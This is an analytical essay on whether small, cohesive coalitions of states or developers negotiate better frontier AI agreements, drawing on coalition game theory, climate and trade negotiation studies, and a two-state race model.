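# Coalition cohesion and negotiating effectiveness in frontier AI agreements

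## What the claim about small, cohesive coalitions says

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Governments have tried to agree on how to contain the dangers since the AI Safety Summit of 2023, but they have produced many declarations and few binding duties. One explanation is that the negotiations involve too many parties, whose positions are too far apart and who have little practice in working together. The corresponding claim about what would succeed is that small, cohesive coalitions of states or AI developers that have cooperated before negotiate better commitments on frontier AI.

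Versions of the claim appear in proposals that otherwise have little in common. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at the University of Cambridge, describes small, closely knit "minilateral" coalitions as part of a way for lesser powers to avoid both submission and acting alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China against the development of AI far beyond human ability. Those two states would be the first members of its governing council, and the paper argues that limiting the number of parties keeps the agreement responsive and flexible.

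An older source for the claim is in political science. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, showed why states that want a strong multilateral organisation might admit members one after another, according to their preferences, instead of all at once. This eases what they called the breadth-depth trade-off, the tendency of an agreement to demand less as more parties join. They checked the argument against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Their argument supports starting small and then expanding, rather than staying small, and there may not be enough time to expand in stages in the case of frontier AI.

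### Five parts of the claim

The claim bundles five conditions, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- The coalition has few members. Every further party brings interests that the text has to satisfy. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, explores whether a trade regime that works by consensus promotes less cooperation as it gains members.
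- The coalition is cohesive. Cohesion means how alike the members' positions are and how well they hold to a common position under pressure. Likeness does not guarantee holding: members with nearly identical views may still drop the common line once a larger power offers one of them a side deal.
- Its members have cooperated before. They know how far to trust each other's word, and they have staff, routines and old drafts to start from. But states that cooperated before are mostly states that agreed before, so a good result may owe more to cohesion than to practice.
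- Veto players are few, or they think alike. A veto player is an actor whose consent any change to the status quo requires. Counting them is different from counting members. In a body of ten that decides by consensus, each of the ten is a veto player, and so is any parliament at home that must ratify the result. In a body of a hundred that votes by simple majority, no single member is.
- The subject changes slowly enough to negotiate over. This is a property of the technology, whatever the coalition looks like. A small and united group may still agree on rules for models that no longer lead the field.

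Real coalitions rarely meet all five conditions. The United States and China would form the smallest possible group, but they are rivals with a short record of cooperation on AI. A group of old allies may be cohesive and used to working together but still contain a dozen veto players.

### Blocs that bargain and groups that bind themselves

"Coalition" has two senses in this literature. One is a bargaining bloc, a group of parties that coordinate their positions inside a larger negotiation. For example, the members of the Alliance of Small Island States agree on a position and press other governments to accept it in the UN climate talks. A bloc that forms around one negotiating subject is an issue-based coalition, while a broad-based coalition works on two or more, as the European Union does in trade and climate talks.

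A signatory coalition is the group of parties that accept an agreement's commitments, whether or not others stay outside. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, for example, some developed countries formed a signatory coalition by accepting numerical limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. The island states had pressed for such limits but accepted none themselves, because the emissions that threatened them came from elsewhere.

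A bloc mostly wants other governments to act, and it needs their consent. Adding members can give its demands more weight but may also make them less clear. A signatory coalition, by contrast, restrains its own members and can go ahead without everyone else. As it grows, its rules cover more of the dangerous activity, but they may become weaker for all members.

Outsiders also affect blocs and signatory coalitions differently. They can refuse a bloc's request, but they can undermine a signatory coalition just by free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Theorists therefore ask whether an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that, without an outside enforcer, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. This test doesn't apply to a bloc. A finding that small blocs won more of their demands in a trade round would not show whether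 ten states that sign their own accord on AI will keep to it, or whether the accord will matter if they do.

Cohesion can also be a misleading sign of negotiating effectiveness. A bloc that never compromises may get what it wants, or it may cause the talks to fail. A coalition of like-minded signatories may reach agreement in a week because the agreement only requires members to do what they were already doing.

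Frontier AI has both bargaining blocs and signatory coalitions. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They called on companies to test models before release and on UN member states to explore a new international institution, much as a bargaining bloc would. In November, nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They form a signatory coalition because they took on duties themselves, though the duties are loosely worded.

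### What "better" can mean

A negotiator may call a commitment better because her side got what it asked for. Bargaining success measures how close the negotiated outcome is to what a party or bloc asked for. It suits statistical work because researchers can compare opening positions with final texts. But a bloc that asks for little, or for what it already expects to get, will score well.

A lawyer or a verification expert is more likely to look at whether the commitments themselves are deep, specific and checkable. Depth of commitment is how far an agreement requires members to act differently from how they would have acted without it. Earlier research had found that states generally comply with regulatory treaties, and do so with little enforcement. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepted this finding but disputed that it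 was reassuring, because states often comply well when they have written treaties that require little of them. The same caution applies to AI texts. In the Paris Declaration, for example, developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and a developer might honour those words without changing anything it does.

An agreement's value to the public depends on whether it reduced the problem. Judging this requires comparing what happened, including among everyone who stayed outside the agreement, with what would have happened without it.

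A hypothetical case shows how widely these meanings can differ. Four mid-sized states, each home to one developer about a year behind the leaders, sign a treaty. Each developer stops training any model that needs more than a fixed amount of computing power. Inspectors from the other three states may enter its data centres without notice, and a proven breach leads to a cut in chip supplies. The commitments are deep, because all four developers had planned larger models, and they are specific and easy to check. But the leading American and Chinese companies keep training larger models. The most dangerous models appear when they would have without the treaty, some engineers from the four states move abroad to work on them, and customers at home buy them. The treaty therefore does little to solve the problem. Whether the bargaining succeeded depends on what the four states wanted. They got all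 of it if they set out only to bind one another, but almost none of it if they had spent two years at the United Nations asking for a worldwide cap.

A much shallower promise might have achieved more if the two leading states had made it. The claim that "small coalitions do better" therefore can't be tested until someone specifies what kind of coalition it covers and what "better" means.

### Why the question is live

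By December 2026, coalitions of nearly every size were working on AI. In February, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which Fortune (2026) described as nonbinding. In November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted ten principles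 of their own, which LaCasse described in early December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

Diplomats disagree about which of these formats deserves their limited time. VOA reported that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, asked about the ten-country declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the sector. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who compares AI with nuclear weapons but proposes a coalition of democracies, whereas the main arms-control treaties of the nuclear age included both superpowers. An open format can also fail to attract major powers. Any leader could endorse the September call for control, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted the United States, China, the United Kingdom,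 France, Japan and India among the absent.

### Why the evidence comes from trade and climate talks

Agreements on frontier AI are too few and too new for statistical analysis. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's count of hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and principles. Most of these, however, are not agreements between states with commitments that a researcher could score. Natorski adds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations. The same governments recur from one text to the next, so even a longer list would contain few independent cases.

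Trade and climate talks offer more evidence, because governments have met repeatedly for decades, in shifting blocs, and have left written positions that can be compared with the results. Security agreements are an alternative, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from treaties on technologies with both civilian and military uses. The stakes of security agreements are closer to those of AI, but there are fewer of them, and their negotiators kept more of the record secret. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that AI combines a danger on the scale of nuclear and biological weapons with the kind of forgone economic benefit familiar from environmental rules. On that reading, climate talks are a fair guide to the economic cost of restraint, but they reveal little about the fear that might lead states to accept it.

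Four differences limit the comparison. The first is that few actors can build frontier models, while every country emits greenhouse gases. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* points to the concentration of computing power, talent, data and model ownership, and concludes that mid-sized economies likely face insurmountable barriers to building frontier models independently. An agreement between two well-chosen members could cover most frontier AI activity, while one among twenty others could cover almost none, so a finding about the number of members transfers badly unless it also accounts for who they are.

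An AI agreement would restrain work done by private developers, some of whom now sign texts alongside governments. In trade and climate talks, companies lobby hard, but governments make the treaties. Natorski, whose material runs to mid-2025, argues that states still make the decisions on AI too, from setting the agenda to carrying out agreements. But governments in a united coalition may have developers at home who are not united, and the studies of trade and climate blocs measure cohesion only among governments.

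AI also moves faster than the older subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes AI from climate change by its speed, more diverse actors and more immediate competition. Finke expects governments to change their views of the risks and benefits more quickly than in other policy fields, so he expects signatories to want a practical way to withdraw. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would fall at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

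The difference that counts most against the claim is that a country can gain more by staying out of an AI agreement than by staying out of a climate agreement. In both cases it avoids the cost of complying and still benefits from others' restraint, but a country outside an AI agreement may also overtake those that stopped. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, a gap that a one-sided pause could close within a year. The usual example of a successful agreement is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its results to clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical and keep selling refrigerators, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

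## How large a self-enforcing agreement can be

A country is harder to bring into an agreement the more it gains by staying out. In the early 1990s economists used this idea to work out how many countries would sign a pollution treaty that nobody could enforce. They borrowed the method from the theory of cartels, in which each firm wants the others to keep prices high while it sells more.

In the resulting participation game, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A coalition is self-enforcing if it is internally stable (no member gains by leaving) and externally stable (no outsider gains by joining). Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also required that members do better than they would with no agreement.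 They found that such coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was similarly pessimistic about what treaties could achieve, both in a game of this kind and in a repeated game.

### A worked example

Suppose ten parties are developing a dangerous technology. A party that holds back loses 100, but its restraint makes everyone safer, which is worth 35 to each of the ten, including itself. No party would hold back alone, because it would lose 100 and gain only 35. If two hold back together, each loses 100 and gains 70. With three, each gains 105 and comes out 5 ahead.

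| Parties that restrain themselves | Each of them nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −30 | 70 |
| 3 | 5 | 105 |
| 4 | 40 | 140 |
| 10 | 250 | no outsiders |

Only a coalition of three is stable. If one member leaves, the other two would lose 30 each by continuing, so they give up and the leaver gets 0 instead of 5. A fourth party would net 40 by joining but gets 105 by staying out. A coalition of four would break up because any member could get 105 instead of 40 by leaving. The remaining three would still find it worthwhile to continue.

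Each party that holds back adds the same amount to the total, so these three capture 75% of the gain from full cooperation if there are four parties, 30% if there are ten, and 3% if there are 100.

The three members' commitments are deep, since each gives up 100, but they would be just as deep in a coalition of ten. The coalition is small because the other seven parties prefer to free-ride, and its small size does not improve the terms. If someone could compel a fourth party to join, the ten parties together would gain another 250. The tendency of stable agreements to be small is therefore not a reason to keep the next one small.

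Raising the stakes makes the coalition smaller. If one party's restraint is worth 15 to each party, a coalition needs seven members before restraint benefits them, and they capture 70% of a possible gain of 500. If it is worth 60, two members are enough, and they capture 20% of a possible 5,000. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, summarised Barrett's prediction as agreements being "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox and writes that almost all studies of climate agreements find it.

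Even the members' small profit is partly due to rounding. They would break even at 2.86 members, and they earn 5 each only because the number of members must be whole. *International environmental negotiations* makes this point for a general class of payoffs, attributing the gains from cooperation in earlier simulations to an "integer effect".

A second agreement among three of the remaining parties would raise the captured share from 30% to 60% if there are ten parties, but only from 3% to 6% if there are 100. The VoxEU article reports the same pattern from a model with two treaties, and concludes that it would be better to negotiate with the twenty or so largest emitters than to split the United Nations into smaller groups. This is encouraging for frontier AI, which has few leading developers. But the example assumes that restraint is all or nothing, which makes the result more favorable.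 In Nordhaus's version, countries choose how much to cut, and each coalition counts only the damage to its own members. Ten identical countries then form five pairs, and the average carbon price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level.

### Making it worthwhile to join

Some theorists think a stable coalition could include everyone. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this optimistic thesis from cooperative game theory with the pessimistic one. Much depends on what the others do when one party leaves. If the other nine in the example always stopped cooperating, each party would be choosing between 250 inside and nothing outside, and all ten would stay. But the nine would still net 215 each by continuing without the party that left, so carrying out the threat would hurt them too. For this reason, Nordhaus doubts that such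 punishments can hold a large group together.

Members could also pay others to join. A fourth party loses 65 by joining, while the three existing members gain 35 each, or 105 in total. They could therefore pay it 70 and still come out ahead. But each payer would then do better by leaving and letting the rest continue. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

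A members-only benefit can enlarge or shrink the stable coalition, depending on its size. Without one, a party that joins gives up 100 and gains 35 from its own restraint, so it loses 65 however many others have joined. If the benefit exceeds 65, every party does better by joining, and the stable coalition grows from three to ten. A benefit of 40 instead shrinks it to two, because two members are then enough to make restraint worthwhile for them. A third would net 45 by staying but 70 by leaving, since the other two would continue without it.

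Nordhaus's climate club penalizes outsiders, which has the same effect as a benefit for members. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined at any price tested. At $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100 the club achieved little except at the highest tariffs.

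He calculates that if the other high-income countries have joined at $25, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside when there is no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside, mostly because it avoids the other members' tariffs and collects its own.

A club of this kind needs to be large. At $100, so few regions joined that the tariff covered little of the outsiders' trade, and they could ignore it. The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid them from doing so. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

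For frontier AI, the members-only benefit might be access to advanced chips or to the members' best models. Four mid-sized states could offer little of either, but even a small club could offer a great deal if it included the main chip producers.

### When outsiders speed up

The example so far assumes that outsiders carry on as before. In AI, they may speed up to overtake the parties that hold back. Suppose this cancels 12 of the 35 that each member's restraint is worth. Three members would then each give up 100 to gain 69, and restraint would be worthwhile only with at least five members. The stable coalition grows from three to five, but the total net gain falls from 750 to 650, leaving aside what outsiders gain by speeding up, because five parties must now hold back to provide about as much safety as three did before.

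When outsiders react more strongly, only an agreement of all ten is worth having. If even one outsider can cancel 25 of the 35, nine members would each give up 100 to gain 90. Once all ten have joined, nobody wants to leave, because the agreement would then collapse. But they can't build it by adding one member at a time, because the members of any smaller group would lose more than they gain.

In published results, the effect of outsiders' reactions on a coalition depends on who moves first. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in an earlier working paper of the same title, found that large coalitions can be stable when countries' environments affect one another little, or when pollution from abroad hardly changes the harm that a country's own pollution does. In those cases outsiders have little reason to respond to what members do. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions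 cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, studied coalitions that set their targets before outsiders act. In that setting, more responsive outsiders strengthen the coalition's position as leader and allow it to grow. But this happens when cutting emissions is cheap, and countries would then make much the same cuts without a coalition.

### Challenges and tests

The small coalitions in this literature come from models that assume particular formulas for costs and benefits. Karp and Simon (2013), in *Participation games and international environmental agreements*, dropped those formulas and identified conditions under which a stable coalition can be large even when there is much to gain from cooperation. They also calculated the smallest reduction in costs that would support a coalition of any given size. Their result refutes the view that theory rules out large agreements, but it doesn't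 show that any real problem meets the conditions. Applying it to AI would require knowing how the cost of restraint rises as developers hold back more, and whether research could lower that cost. Battaglini and Harstad, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that wide participation can also become feasible when countries renegotiate repeatedly and only large coalitions commit for the long term.

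Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory*, modelled 12 world regions instead of identical countries and estimated each region's costs and benefits of cutting greenhouse gas emissions over a century. They compared open membership, in which any region may join, with exclusive membership, in which existing members vote on newcomers. They also varied whether regions could form several coalitions at once and whether members shared the gains through payments. The four payment schemes divided the gains equally, by population, by ability to pay (so that poorer regions received more), or by gross domestic product (GDP).

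The table shows the best stable outcome under some of these rules. Its third column gives the increase in global welfare over no cooperation, as a share of the increase that all 12 regions could achieve together.

| Rules | Best stable outcome | Share of possible gain | Emissions cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments, open membership | No stable coalition | 0% | 7.4% |
| No payments, unanimous vote on newcomers, one coalition | China and the energy exporters | 6% | 8.2% |
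| No payments, unanimous vote on newcomers, several coalitions | Four coalitions, nine regions | 15% | 9.6% |
| Payments by GDP, open membership, one coalition | European Union and China | 24% | 11.3% |
| Payments by GDP, majority vote on newcomers, several coalitions | Four coalitions, nine regions | 33% | 12.6% |
| Full cooperation | Not stable under any rules tested | 100% | 31.9% |

Exclusive membership helped, and so did allowing several small coalitions. This is the best support that the theory of self-enforcing agreements offers for the claim about small coalitions. Open membership can admit regions such as Japan, which would benefit a lot from lower emissions but can reduce its own only at high cost. The coalition would then have to make larger cuts, and most of the extra cuts would fall to regions that can make them cheaply, such as China. Under exclusive membership, existing members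 can prevent this by voting on who joins.

The number of members did not reliably predict success. Four eight-region coalitions that shared their gains by population achieved less than a coalition of only the European Union and China. Similarity between members did not explain the result either. The European Union wanted deep cuts, China could make them cheaply, and moderate payments made it worthwhile for both to cooperate. The schemes that favoured poorer regions did worse because they required such large payments that rich regions had little reason to stay.

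These simulations assume that each coalition does whatever is best for its members in total, which real negotiators seldom do. Finus and colleagues cite preliminary work in which coalitions with more modest targets grew larger and achieved more than small coalitions with ideal targets. If that holds, a small group may be wrong to insist on the deepest possible commitments.

Gosnell and Tavoni, in *Bargaining in Climate Change Negotiations*, tested something closer to a bargaining bloc. In their laboratory experiment, 336 people negotiated in groups of six, with each person representing a country. Each group started with £100 and had to agree on how much of it to keep. The limit was £60 in the first two rounds and fell by £10 every two rounds. A group that had not agreed after eight rounds kept only a tenth of its money. In most groups, four "poor" countries had £10 each and two "rich" ones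 had £30 each. In some of these groups, the poor, the rich or both could first make a side deal, which put a binding and public cap on what its members could demand.

| Groups | Average round of agreement | Groups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth, no side deals | 2.5 | 0 of 11 |
| Unequal wealth, no side deals | 3.1 | 2 of 14 |
| Side deal among the poor | 2.3 | 1 of 10 |
| Side deal among the rich | 3.5 | 0 of 10 |
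| Side deals among both | 3.1 | 0 of 11 |

Gosnell and Tavoni conclude that committing in advance promotes cooperation, but the evidence is thin. Only the side deal among the poor brought faster agreement, and the difference in failures is two groups out of 14 against one out of 31. They also found that the rich demanded more after the poor had cooperated, so a bloc's early concession may let others take advantage of it. Nobody in the experiment could stay outside the agreement, because all six demands in a group had to fit under the limit. This removes the form of free-riding that keeps coalitions small in the participation game.

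### Starting small and letting others in

Supporters of small coalitions often see them as a beginning. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected admitting states in stages to produce a deeper agreement. Suppose that five states would like to cut some dangerous activity by 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If all five form an organisation and decide by majority, they settle on the middle figure, 30%. If the three most ambitious states start alone, they settle on 40%. They can then require a three-quarters majority for any change and admit the other two later. Three of the five members would now prefer a lower figure, but changing it takes four votes, so all five are bound to 40%.

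This works only if the last two states want to join on those terms. The European Union can require applicants to adopt its existing law because membership gives them access to its market. In the worked example, membership offers no comparable benefit, so no fourth state would ever join the three founders. If outsiders react strongly enough, the founders end up worse off than if they had never started. Finus and colleagues mention preliminary results from a model with identical countries, which suggest that joining in sequence makes free-riding worse. Nordhaus leaves open whether a climate club would begin with a grand conference or with a few countries that invite others.

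The political scientist Michael Gilligan objected in 2004 that the trade-off between breadth and depth exists only if every member must accept the same terms. If the five states can each promise a different cut, admitting the state that offers 10% does not reduce the cut of the state that offers 50%, so there is no reason to delay its admission. An AI agreement could similarly put strict duties on states with frontier developers and lighter ones on other states.

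When members get different terms, someone can always put together a new majority to change them. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions sharing a gain of 300. They first agree on 100 each, but two of them can then propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. He thinks the national targets in the Kyoto Protocol were vulnerable to this, and he prefers a single carbon price because it leaves less to haggle over. Gilligan's objection is strongest where the differences follow from an obvious fact, such as which states have frontier developers, and weakest where members have to bargain over every figure.

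### Two states in a race

An agreement between two AI powers looks different from the participation game, because neither can leave and expect the other to keep complying. Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse such an agreement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. These guarantees are proposed devices on AI chips that could prove how someone has used a chip, or block forbidden uses.

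In their model, a state that keeps to the agreement gets 1 as long as the other does too. If it cheats, the other state eventually finds out and an open race begins. The race ends in catastrophe with probability c, which leaves both states with 0. Otherwise the state that cheated first wins with probability p and gets V, and the loser gets 0. Cheating is therefore worth V × (1 − c) × p, and both states stay in as long as this is less than 1. The chance of catastrophe must exceed

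1 − 1 / (V × p).

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that the first state to cheat has an 80% chance of winning. Then V × p is 1.2, and both states stay in the agreement if they believe that a race carries a risk of catastrophe above 17%. If the chance of winning stays at 80%, this threshold rises to 38% when winning is worth 2 and to 58% when it is worth 3.

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 and a risk of 10%. With these values, the agreement holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. They consider the 10% roughly consistent with a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The 1.5 is a compromise between a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount, which would put the number between 2 and 10, and one that cares little for anything beyond what it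 already has. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this number, and a government that expects AI to bring lasting dominance might well choose a higher one.

The paper also gives the wrong formula for the level of risk above which no advantage from cheating could break the agreement. It gives 1/V, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/V. When winning is worth 3 (V = 3), the correct figure is 67%, not 33%, so the published formula would make an agreement look safe when it isn't.

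Quick detection helps because it reduces the cheater's head start. If winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat has less than a two-thirds chance of winning, both states stay in the agreement even if they see no danger in a race. Chips that only report violations would keep the cheater's chance fairly close to one half, since the other state could respond at once. Chips that block violations might raise it, because a state that secretly found a way around the chips would be racing against a rival still bound by the rules.

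The leading state has more reason than the lagging state to refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer it concessions, which would work like a members-only benefit. If the concessions raised the leader's value of cooperating from 1 to 1.2, it would join at any risk above zero, even with an 80% chance of winning.

Two of the model's simplifications make the agreement look more stable than it might be. The first is that losing to a rival is worth 0, although a state would probably rather lose than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the risk from an open race needed to keep both states in the agreement rises from 17% to 21%. The second is that the model includes only two states. Suppose a third country continues to develop AI and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even while both states comply. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 to each of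 them, and the risk from an open race would have to exceed 25%.

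## Whether larger or smaller blocs win more in trade and climate talks

The participation game explains why a group of signatories may stay small, but not why a bargaining bloc would, since a country can often join a bloc without giving anything up. Researchers have studied which blocs win by comparing what governments asked for in real talks with what they got. Two studies from 2012 come closest to testing whether small blocs do better. The study of trade talks found that larger blocs succeeded more often, while the study of climate talks provides only indirect evidence about blocs.

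### What countries won at Cancún

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, measured how well individual countries did in the UN climate talks. His team asked delegates for their country's position on eight issues, including emission targets, money for poorer countries and ways to verify what each country had done. Most positions lay on a scale from 0 to 100. On paying for adaptation to climate change, for example, 0 stood for voluntary financing by the private sector, and 100 for mandatory financing of around $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. Weiler placed the Cancún Agreements of December 2010 on the same scales and calculated

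success = (1 − |position − outcome| / largest possible distance) × 100

The vertical bars mean that a country loses as much by asking for ten points too many as by asking for ten too few.

Suppose the outcome on adaptation money was 80. The largest possible distance is then 80, for a country that asked for 0. Countries that asked for 100 or 60 are each 20 points away and score 75, while one that asked for 20 scores 25. If the country that asked for 100 had instead asked for 90 and the negotiators had agreed on the same text, it would have scored 87.5 but received no more money.

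The 58 respondents were 56 countries, the European Union and an adviser who answered for the least developed countries. Some delegates skipped questions, so the data contain 382 of a possible 464 scores. The team interviewed only one delegate per country in nearly every case. As a check, Weiler compared the answers on three issues with the countries' written submissions and found correlations of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.69.

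He also calculated an overall score for each country, giving more weight to issues that the country, or its main bloc, spoke about more often. The scores depend heavily on these weights. Georgia got exactly what it asked for on developing countries' emissions but tied for last with an overall score of 0, so that issue must have carried no weight for it. The formula also favours uneven results. A country that wins everything on one of two equally weighted issues and nothing on the other scores 71, while a country that gets halfway on both scores 50.

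The table shows how each characteristic was related to success on a single issue when the others stayed the same, according to one of his models.

| Difference between countries | Difference in success score |
|---|---|
| Twice the GDP | +2.6 |
| Most rather than least vulnerable to climate change | +16 |
| One more percentage point of global emissions | −0.8 |
| Position ten points further from the average | −9 |

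Members of a bloc combine their economic power, and the largest economies are many thousands of times the size of the smallest. After accounting for GDP, Weiler found that delegation size made no difference to how much a country won. Threats and other hard tactics also made no difference, and cooperative tactics helped only on issues that a country cared about a great deal.

The most consistent result was that countries with extreme positions scored lower. It was statistically significant at the 99% level in every model, and Weiler calls it probably his strongest finding. Part of the result is arithmetic, because if the outcome lies near the average position, a country far from the average is also far from the outcome and must score low. The result therefore shows that the Cancún text landed somewhere in the middle, but not that a country with extreme demands would have obtained a better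 text by moderating them.

The scores of the largest parties are less tidy than the general pattern.

| Party | Average distance from the mean position | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 12.9 | 81.8 |
| India | 16.7 | 35.1 |
| China | 20.6 | 48.9 |
| Russia | 34.7 | 77.9 |
| United States | 52.8 | 15.4 |

Russia took more extreme positions than India or China but did much better. It had the highest score of all on developed countries' emission targets.

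A state can score low on an agreement's wording and still take on few obligations. The United States scored 0 on both issues about who should pay, because developed countries jointly promised to mobilise $100 billion a year, whereas it had preferred voluntary donations and market mechanisms. But the text did not assign any country a share, and Weiler expected the United States to provide only a small part of the money. A state can also be compensated elsewhere. Bolivia did poorly in the climate talks, but the UN General Assembly recognised access to clean water and sanitation as a human right, which Bolivia had long wanted.

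None of these models includes the size or cohesion of a bloc. Weiler assigned each country to its most important bloc only to adjust his uncertainty estimates, since members of the same bloc tend to behave alike. That adjustment is rough because there are only seven blocs.

His ranking still allows a crude comparison between two blocs that each had more than two dozen members. Nine EU member states appear in it, with scores between 65 and 83 and an average of 74. Seven members of the Alliance of Small Island States scored between 0 and 50, with an average of 29. Both blocs coordinated their positions, but the European states were much richer, and the EU's position was closer to the middle. If wealth and moderation matter as much for blocs as for countries, a rich and moderate bloc should do better than a poor and demanding one, whatever its size, and a cohesive bloc that holds firmly to an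 extreme demand should score poorly.

### Thirty-one trade coalitions

In *The Bigger, the Better*, Cepaluni, Galdino and de Oliveira (2012) used case studies to compare coalitions in world trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and, from 1995, its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). For each of 31 coalitions, they recorded how many members it had at the start, whether it worked on one subject or several, and whether it achieved most of its aims.

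Issue-based coalitions succeeded in 12 of 19 cases (63%) and broad-based ones in 5 of 12 (42%). Cepaluni and colleagues treated every possible success rate as equally likely, then updated on the cases, and estimated a 0.87 probability that issue-based coalitions succeed more often. A conventional significance test showed no clear difference. With so few cases, coding two of the issue-based successes as failures would have lowered the probability to about 0.7.

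The evidence was stronger for size than for scope. In a model that included both, the effect of size was positive and statistically significant at the 95% level, while the positive effect of scope was significant only at the 90% level. The model used the logarithm of the number of members, so it treats growth from 5 to 10 members as equivalent to growth from 50 to 100. Cepaluni and colleagues advise governments to form large coalitions that stick to one issue.

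They attribute this to the way GATT and the WTO take decisions. Both work by consensus, so one state can formally block a text as effectively as fifty can. But a state that holds out alone loses prestige and may face retaliation later. States therefore tend to side with a large coalition, in the hope of getting at least some of their demands met, unless their position is strong enough to stand alone.

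This mechanism depends more on a bloc's share of the forum than on its number of members. In a forum of 20, a bloc of 15 leaves the other five states isolated if they refuse, but in a forum of 190 the same bloc may be the isolated party.

### How far the trade result can be trusted

The judgments of success come from the experts who wrote the case studies, and Cepaluni and colleagues say they accepted these judgments largely uncritically. They report surprising agreement among the experts, but this is less reassuring because the experts knew how the talks had ended and some belonged to the same research network.

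A coalition could also count as successful for avoiding critical losses, so some of the 17 successes may be cases in which a bloc stopped a measure it opposed. A bloc that wants binding rules on frontier AI needs other governments to accept new duties, which is harder than stopping them from adopting a text.

The sample includes only coalitions with clear goals and identifiable members, so those that fell apart quickly are likely to be missing. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The study would overstate the advantage of size if large coalitions often collapse early because their members can't agree, and understate it if small ones collapse more often because nobody takes them seriously.

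States may also join a coalition because they expect it to win, in which case its likely success would explain its size rather than the reverse. Counting members at the start helps, because it leaves out states that joined once the coalition looked likely to win. But a popular cause may still attract many founders, and might have won with half as many. Cepaluni and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effect of size for this reason.

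The 31 cases are also not all separate coalitions, because each distinct phase of a coalition counts as its own case. The Cairns Group, a coalition of agricultural exporters, counts as a success for putting farm trade on the agenda of the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations of 1986 to 1994. It counts as a failure after November 1992, when the United States and the European Community settled their differences over agriculture at Blair House in Washington. The group lost influence because the two largest trading powers had made a deal without it, and having more members might not have helped.

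### Two fights over drug patents

Cepaluni and colleagues examined two cases more closely to see how size might work. Both concerned patents on medicines.

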